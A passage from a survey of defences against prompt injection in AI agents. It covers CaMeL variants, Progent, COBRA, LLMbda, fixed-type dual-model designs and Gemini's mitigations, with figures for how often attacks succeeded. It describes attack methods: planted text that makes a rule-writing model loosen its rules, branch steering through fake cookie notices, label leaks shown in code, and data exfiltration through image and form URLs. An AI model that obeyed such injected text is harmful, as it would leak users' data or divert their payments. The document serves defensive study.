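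Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and variables, which that model can use by name but can't see. The interpreter won't send an instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their labels when they reach the next agent.

In the invoice case, the outsider's claim that the bookkeeper confirmed the new account would reach the finance agent as a variable with the email's label. The finance agent might query its quarantined model about whether the bookkeeper had approved the change and get the answer "yes", but that answer would inherit the label, so a policy could reject it as proof of approval. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL to support such policies but didn't use any in their experiments.

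They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate copies and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 percent is about nine of 4,745 runs, all cases of boundary laundering. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how common boundary laundering would be if attackers aimed for it, although the Slack experiment clearly shows how it happens.

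On AssetOpsBench, a set of 112 usable industrial maintenance tasks, separate copies of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some runs, one agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, which the next agent's program treated as the requested ones.

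### An attacker who knows the rules

AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, as did the tests that made earlier defences look strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, from June 2026, warns that the same mistake could be recurring with designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. The paper also reports a small test of Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments.

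Ordinary code enforces Progent's rules, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the task goes on. The researchers targeted that model with planted text that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the rules. They used the small model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas with every attack goal in that area, and repeated the study three times.

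| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect that its milder wording, meant for the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, the attack was too weak to show whether Progent is a strong defence. The office figures don't show this either, because the small model didn't follow the planted commands even without a defence. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed by about two fifths and needed around 15 times as many model calls.

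This is mild evidence that rules in ordinary code are harder to beat than a filter. It comes from one handwritten attack on one defence, Progent, which doesn't track where values come from, so the result doesn't apply to CaMeL or FIDES. The researchers left open whether an attacker could succeed using only actions that the rules already allow.

### Choosing between permitted actions

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear there. An average plan contained about 40 conditional branches, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo's tasks. At each branch, a quarantined model checks, for example, whether a cookie banner is visible on the screen. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models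 on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

An outsider can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Labels help little here because a policy can list the accounts a payment tool accepts, but a click might open a tab or confirm a transfer, depending on what's under the pointer.

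Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured the problem on simulated websites for tasks such as bank transfers and warehouse orders. Of 74 attacks, 90.5 percent succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8 percent against the adapted CaMeL, so separating the two models made almost no difference to these attacks. The adapted CaMeL had no data policies, though, so its figure doesn't measure how well full labels would work where tools have clear meanings.

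Their own design, COBRA, checks the web request that a click produces. Before the agent sees any page, the privileged model gives each branch of the plan a list of permitted sites, operations and values. A proxy, a program between the agent and the internet, blocks any request outside the list for the current branch. If the plan needs a sensitive value that no trusted source supplies, COBRA asks the user for it at the start. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark and kept 97 percent of the performance on harmless tasks. When the researchers switched off the protection that each set of attacks targeted, 87.4 percent of the attacks succeeded, so the checks account for the result.

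Zingrillo and colleagues built both the defence and the benchmark, so attackers with different ideas may do better. COBRA also can't tell whether the condition for a branch is true. If a plan lets the agent approve or reject a loan depending on what a page says, an outsider who controls the page can still choose the outcome.

### Leaks that the labels miss

An outsider can sometimes learn a secret without receiving any value that carries a secret label. Garby and colleagues describe a program that works roughly like this:

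```
rich = True
small = True
if balance > threshold:
    small = False
if small:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider", "rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter sets `small` to False, labels it as secret, and skips the line that would have changed `rich`. CaMeL updates a label only when a line runs, so `rich` keeps its public label. The email goes out, and the outsider learns that the balance is high. CaMeL would have blocked the email if the plan had tested the balance directly, because it does track the conditions behind the lines that run.

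The outsider doesn't write the plan, so this leak happens only if the privileged model writes a program of this shape. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a variant in which the outsider has more influence. The quarantined model answers a question about private notes, and the answer determines the plan's next step. A planted instruction makes the answer depend on the notes' contents. If the labels track data but not the choice of branch, anyone who can see the next step learns what the notes contain, one yes-or-no answer at a time.

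Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. CaMeL reruns a plan after it fails, and whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret. A single attempt reveals at most one bit, which most security systems of this kind allow. But CaMeL doesn't track labels in the loop that restarts the plan, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry failed plans, but it still has the leak in the program above.

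FIDES allows some leaks by design. It tracks secret values but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

Garby and colleagues' alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every operation, including the choice of branch, passes on labels. They proved that the labels hold for any program in the language and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent performed as well as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. So it's possible to close these gaps without failing more tasks, at least on this set.

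### When the email has to decide

All these designs work best when the user's request alone determines what the assistant should do, but many requests don't. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* gives the example of asking an assistant to read an email and, if it's a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The sender's text then has to determine whether the assistant acts, which is the influence these designs try to remove.

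Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. They do in 5 percent of the office tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks, but in about 43 percent of the Slack tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payments, as it is designed to, even though the user wanted them. FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text influence the plan, which would be enough to recognise a meeting request but not to supply an account number.

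CaMeL handles this by prompting the user for approval, though its designers acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start approving everything. In the invoice case, a policy that allows payments to accounts in the supplier file would keep prompts rare, since most invoices go to accounts already listed there. The bookkeeper would mainly get prompts about new suppliers and changed accounts, and could phone the supplier to check those.

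The user can also defeat the labels without noticing. The labels work only if somebody correctly marks where each piece of text entered the system, and most of the designs treat whatever the user types as trusted. If the bookkeeper copies the new account number from the email and pastes it into the request, CaMeL labels it as the bookkeeper's own, and the payment goes through.

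## System designs that protect the person who reads the answer

CaMeL isn't designed to stop text-to-text attacks, such as an email that makes the assistant tell the bookkeeper that the new bank details passed a check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* calls this an "undefended channel" that grows as people act on more of what agents write.

FIDES leaves the same gap. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as "inconsequential", so they check policies only before tool calls. But in their model of an agent, the final answer carries a label like any other value, and a developer could check that label before displaying the answer. The label would show that the summary depends on an outsider's email. The software couldn't simply block every such summary, because the bookkeeper asked for one.

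Vendors haven't always treated misleading text as a flaw. HiddenLayer's *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability* demonstrated phishing through Gemini in Gmail and tampering with what Gemini reported about Google Slides. According to HiddenLayer, Google viewed some of the outputs as "Intended Behaviors".

### Why a useful summary has to depend on the email

In computer security, noninterference is an exact standard for keeping one thing from influencing another. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes its classical form as a test of whether changing a protected input can affect an output that someone observes. Researchers mostly apply it to secrets, which must not affect what an outsider sees. The version that protects a reader reverses the direction, so changing the untrusted input must not change the trusted output.

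Let A(u, e) be the assistant's answer to the request u after it reads the email e. Noninterference then requires

A(u, e) = A(u, e′) for every pair of emails e and e′

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the requirement applies to the probability of each answer. Garby and colleagues proved a probabilistic guarantee of this kind for LLMbda.

Suppose one email from a supplier contains an invoice for $4,800 and another cancels the order. Noninterference requires the same summary for both, so any summary that reports what the email says breaks the rule. An assistant could comply by always answering "The supplier has sent you an email", but the bookkeeper wouldn't learn what it said.

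A weaker standard has to permit some influence and forbid the rest. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* does this for leaked secrets by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An injection counts as a leak only if it reveals something that no email could have gotten from the reference agent.

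In one of the paper's examples, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who plants a command to send the calendar gains nothing, because they could have gotten it with an ordinary meeting request. If the attacker also gets a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because no meeting request would have gotten them the code.

The paper doesn't cover attacks that leak nothing, but the comparison is also helpful for summaries. An assistant that never obeyed the outsider would still report the claim about the bank details, and a careful one would attribute it to the email. A reasonable standard is therefore that the email may determine only the words inside the quotation marks. If an answer consists of a frame F and a quotation Q, then F(u, e) = F(u, e′) must hold for every pair of emails e and e′, while Q may vary.

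LLMbda has a command, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted. If a policy allowed only trusted text in the assistant's own voice, a developer who wanted an ordinary summary of untrusted text in that voice would have to use `endorse`. A reviewer could then find every place where a developer made that decision, though marking a summary as trusted wouldn't make it true.

### Fixed answers in place of free text

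A developer can reduce an outsider's influence by restricting what the model may answer. If a model that reads an email must choose one of N answers, an outsider who controls the model completely can pass on at most log₂ N bits.

| What the model may answer | Possible answers | Most an outsider can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four labels | 4 | 2 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
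| An eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000¹⁰⁰ | 1,561 bits |

The last figure, 100 × log₂ 50,000, is about 1,560 bits, which is enough for a false security alert, a web address and a persuasive story. With two bits, the outsider can only pick from four answers that the developer wrote.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can only label each supplier email "invoice", "change of bank details", "question" or "other". The outsider can no longer make it say that the new details passed a check, but can still get an email mislabeled, for instance by making a change of bank details look like an ordinary invoice.

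The number of bits measures how many messages an outsider can choose from, not how much harm each one does. If the developer asks the model whether the new bank details passed a check, and "yes" releases a $4,800 payment, a one-bit answer is enough for the fraud. The email can't establish whether the details passed, so software should look up the result in the firm's own records instead of the developer asking a model that has only the email. An account number is also risky despite its small size, because the outsider's number has the same format as the supplier's.

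The bits also add up when an agent asks several questions. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a commercial product based on this approach and compares it to the game "Guess Who?". The main agent asks a quarantined model about a document, and that model can reply only with the number of a listed option. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million sets of answers. The outsider still can't write a sentence to the main agent, but can give it a consistent and entirely false picture of the document.

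In *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, also from Archestra, Chi warns against replacing the numbered answers with a free-form summary, because this would undo the separation between the two models.

### What fixed types cost an agent

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed data types as a defense in three agents. In each, a quarantined model read the outside text and could give the main agent only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and items from fixed lists. The quarantined model could also store free text in variables that the main agent couldn't read.

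- **Shopping:** The agent looked for products that matched 500 requests. The quarantined model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The main agent saw the median scores and the number of reviews. The attacker added a command to one review to stop the agent from buying the product.
- **Scheduling:** The agent arranged meetings by email for 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned the other person's emails into a list of time slots. The attacker asked for the private details in the user's calendar.
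- **Bug fixing:** The agent repaired 180 real software bugs. The quarantined model read the bug report and passed on things like file numbers, line numbers and a category of bug. The attacker asked for an extra file in the project.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, with fixed types | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with fixed types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
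| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the planted commands never reach the main agent, so the completion rates are more informative. Fixed types did not measurably lower those rates when a few numbers or time slots contained what the agent needed, but the bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the useful explanations in real bug reports, which the fixed types leave out. They also had to try many sets of types before they found one that worked for that agent.

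The method doesn't prevent deception, because a false review can produce a low score without containing a command. Using the median limits the effect of a single review, but an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can control the median.

The scheduling agent also shows how a design can protect a model without protecting its user. The quarantined model stores a free-text description of the meeting in a variable. The main agent can't read the description, but the software copies it into the user's calendar, where the user can read it. An outsider could therefore still show the user a false statement or a phishing link.

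### Quoting the email under its sender's name

The assistant can quote the outsider's text instead of shortening it to a label. The bookkeeper would then see the supplier's address above the claim that the bank details passed a check, and would know that the assistant hadn't made the claim.

Ordinary code should build this display, because a misled model could leave out the source or name the wrong one. The model would choose a passage, and the code would check that it appears word for word in the email, then print it next to the sender's address from the mail system. The trust labels in CaMeL and FIDES could supply the source.

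The code also has to keep the quotation separate from the rest of the screen. If the email's formatting could close the quotation box, the next line might look like a message from the assistant, like the fake company reply in Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's support console. Showing outside text as plain characters in its own box avoids this.

When the assistant quotes the email, it no longer appears to endorse the message, and the attack becomes ordinary phishing. The bookkeeper may still believe the message, but at least sees the same warning signs as someone reading the email directly.

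A model can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for the important points from ten emails, and one is a genuine warning from the supplier that someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Instructions in another email could make the model omit the warning, even if every quotation it showed was accurate. Having a separate model process each email would prevent this, but would make it harder for the assistant to combine information from several messages.

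Source labels help only if people use them. Li and colleagues' study of compromised agents tested general notices and pop-ups, not labels on individual claims. Researchers could test such labels directly by showing some bookkeepers an ordinary summary and others a quotation labelled with its source, then comparing how many in each group phoned the supplier before paying.

### Controls on links and images

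Links and images are easier to control than sentences because software can recognise them. A link in the assistant's answer could take the bookkeeper to a fake bank page. It could also leak private data through its address, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. An image can leak data the same way without a click, as in EchoLeak.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* traces the controls to early 2023, when the blog's author reported the image problem to Microsoft and OpenAI. In May 2023, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that browsers would generally refuse to load such images. The author found little interest at OpenAI at the time.

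OpenAI has since added a control called Safe Url, which it describes in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. Safe Url is meant to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

Google doesn't load external images in Gemini's answers. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini also checks links using Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces bad ones with the words "suspicious link removed". The security company Tenable tested Gemini from outside. Its researchers report in *The Trifecta* that links went through a google.com address and that Gemini cut some suspicious answers short. They then looked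 for ways to send data out through Gemini's tools, which these controls on the answer don't cover.

Like Copilot, the email assistant Superhuman had an unsafe entry on its list of approved image sites. Willison describes a case from January 2026 in which Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and saves data that arrives in a web address. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

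The program that displays the answer can also leak data. Apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch links to show a preview, and PromptArmor warns that an agent's message can therefore leak data before anyone clicks. The assistant's software therefore has to check the answer before sending it.

In the invoice case, these controls could remove a link to a fake bank page and block an image that leaks the firm's data. They would not remove the false sentence or any phone number beside it. A careful bookkeeper who called that number to check the new details might reach the outsider. The assistant should show the number from the supplier file instead.

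### Scanning the answer before display

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose adding an "output auditing pass" to CaMeL. Software would scan each answer for suspicious links, contradictions with the task and attempts to override instructions, and the user would see only answers that passed.

A PDF might contain an instruction to forward the file to an outside address, written to look like a system message. An assistant that summarises the PDF might repeat the instruction, and an employee might obey it. A scanner that checks the summary has a fair chance of catching this, because a summary shouldn't normally contain orders to its reader.

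Tallam and Miller don't report a test of the audit. They point out that language models score over 90 percent on MNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is weak evidence of how the audit would perform against attacks, because nobody wrote the benchmark's sentences to fool a security check.

The false sentence about the bank details is hard for a scanner to catch. It fits the bookkeeper's request, so comparing it with the task would not expose it. Comparing it with the email would be worse, because the email says the details passed a check, and a test of whether the summary follows from its source would approve the sentence. The scanner could still usefully flag that the assistant left out the words "the email says", but it would need the firm's or the bank's records to find out whether the claim is true.

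Scanning for secrets has a related weakness. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a guard that decoded an agent's output before searching it for confidential data. The guard failed when the model used an encoding that the guard's designers hadn't prepared for. A false statement can pass such a guard without any encoding, because it already looks like ordinary text.

### Confirmation screens that show the real action

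If the assistant asks the bookkeeper to approve a payment, the bookkeeper needs an accurate description of it. An attacker can influence how the model describes an action, so ordinary code should generate the approval screen from the tool call itself. The screen should show the amount, the full account number and where the number came from. It could also show that the number doesn't match the supplier file.

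The approval also has to apply to exactly what the screen showed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares two versions of an email agent that needs Alice's approval before it sends anything. In one, her approval lets the agent send its next message, whatever it contains. An injected command can use up that approval to send her private data, and the agent can't send the reply she approved. In the other, the approval covers only the exact reply she approved.

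Approving the exact reply prevents that leak for an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who also sees when each message goes out can learn only whether the private data is identical to the reply. The paper's framework doesn't cover attacks that divert an action without leaking anything, but the same rule helps in the payment branch, where approval of one account number shouldn't authorise a payment to another.

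In the summary branch, the bookkeeper reads the assistant's answer and changes the supplier file by hand. The assistant never proposes an action, so nothing triggers the exact screen. The firm could make the accounting program require a second person's approval for any change of account number, no matter who makes it.

To keep the number of screens low enough that people still read them, Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk:

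| Tier | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Listing calendar events | Nothing, after a basic check of the source |
| Yellow | Moving a file to a shared folder | Give a quick confirmation if any value is untrusted |
| Red | Sending email or making a payment | Approve it with more than one form of authentication |

They expect this to preserve most legitimate work, but the figure they cite, over 90 percent, comes from tests of access control in other systems. The tiers also rank actions by what the software does. Summarising an email only involves reading data, so it would probably get little scrutiny, even when a person is about to act on the summary.

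*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* points out that when a system asks the user for approval, an attacker can target the user's judgement. A false summary can persuade the user to approve an action on screen, just as it could persuade the bookkeeper to sign.

### Google's changes after the calendar attacks

Google combined several of these protections after Nassi and colleagues showed that planted calendar titles could control Gemini. In a statement printed in their paper, the company says it required confirmation for riskier operations, got better at detecting suspicious links, and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks and many variations in its own tests, and reported that the defences were robust against them.

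Gemini also tells users when these defences act. Google lists two notices, one for a blocked security risk and another that reads "Some content was excluded for security reasons". The second warns the reader that the answer may be incomplete, but its wording doesn't identify the missing email or its sender. Without knowing which message Gemini left out, the bookkeeper can't easily tell whether the omission matters.

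*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps its defences up to date. Staff can quickly change the rules for confirmations, links and sequences of tool calls. Updating the classifiers takes longer because Google first generates variations of each new attack and then retrains the classifiers. Google tests products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a defence, but Gavish gives no attack success rates from these tests.

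Most of these measures look for commands, bad links or risky actions, so they could stop many phishing messages but would probably miss a bare false claim about bank details.

Nassi and colleagues also published lower risk ratings. These are the ratings for the four threats that affect what a person reads or hears:

| Threat | Original rating | Revised rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Very high | Medium |
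| Abuse | High | Low |
| Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

For the new ratings, the researchers used their own judgement to rate defences that they had proposed themselves. These included keeping each agent's context separate, screening inputs and outputs, and limiting how many tools Gemini can use in a row. The ratings did not come from a test of Google's fixes, although the paper's abstract describes them as a response to "deployed mitigations", which could suggest that they did.

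The researchers also proposed running each session twice, with and without the outside data, and asking the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. This amounts to a practical test of noninterference. It suits actions, because a question about today's meetings shouldn't open a window, whatever the calendar contains. But removing an email always changes a useful summary of it, so the test doesn't suit summaries. The researchers still list it among the defences against phishing and spam.

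The lower ratings depend entirely on the attacks becoming less likely. Nassi and colleagues scored six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and averaged them. With their defences in place, the average is

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

An average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and phishing would return to high under the paper's table.

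The low scores are based on the assumption that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced expertise, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. SafeBreach's later attacks on Gemini got past Google's confirmation step with ordinary phone messages, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic for the real product. However, Google's defences differed from the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated.
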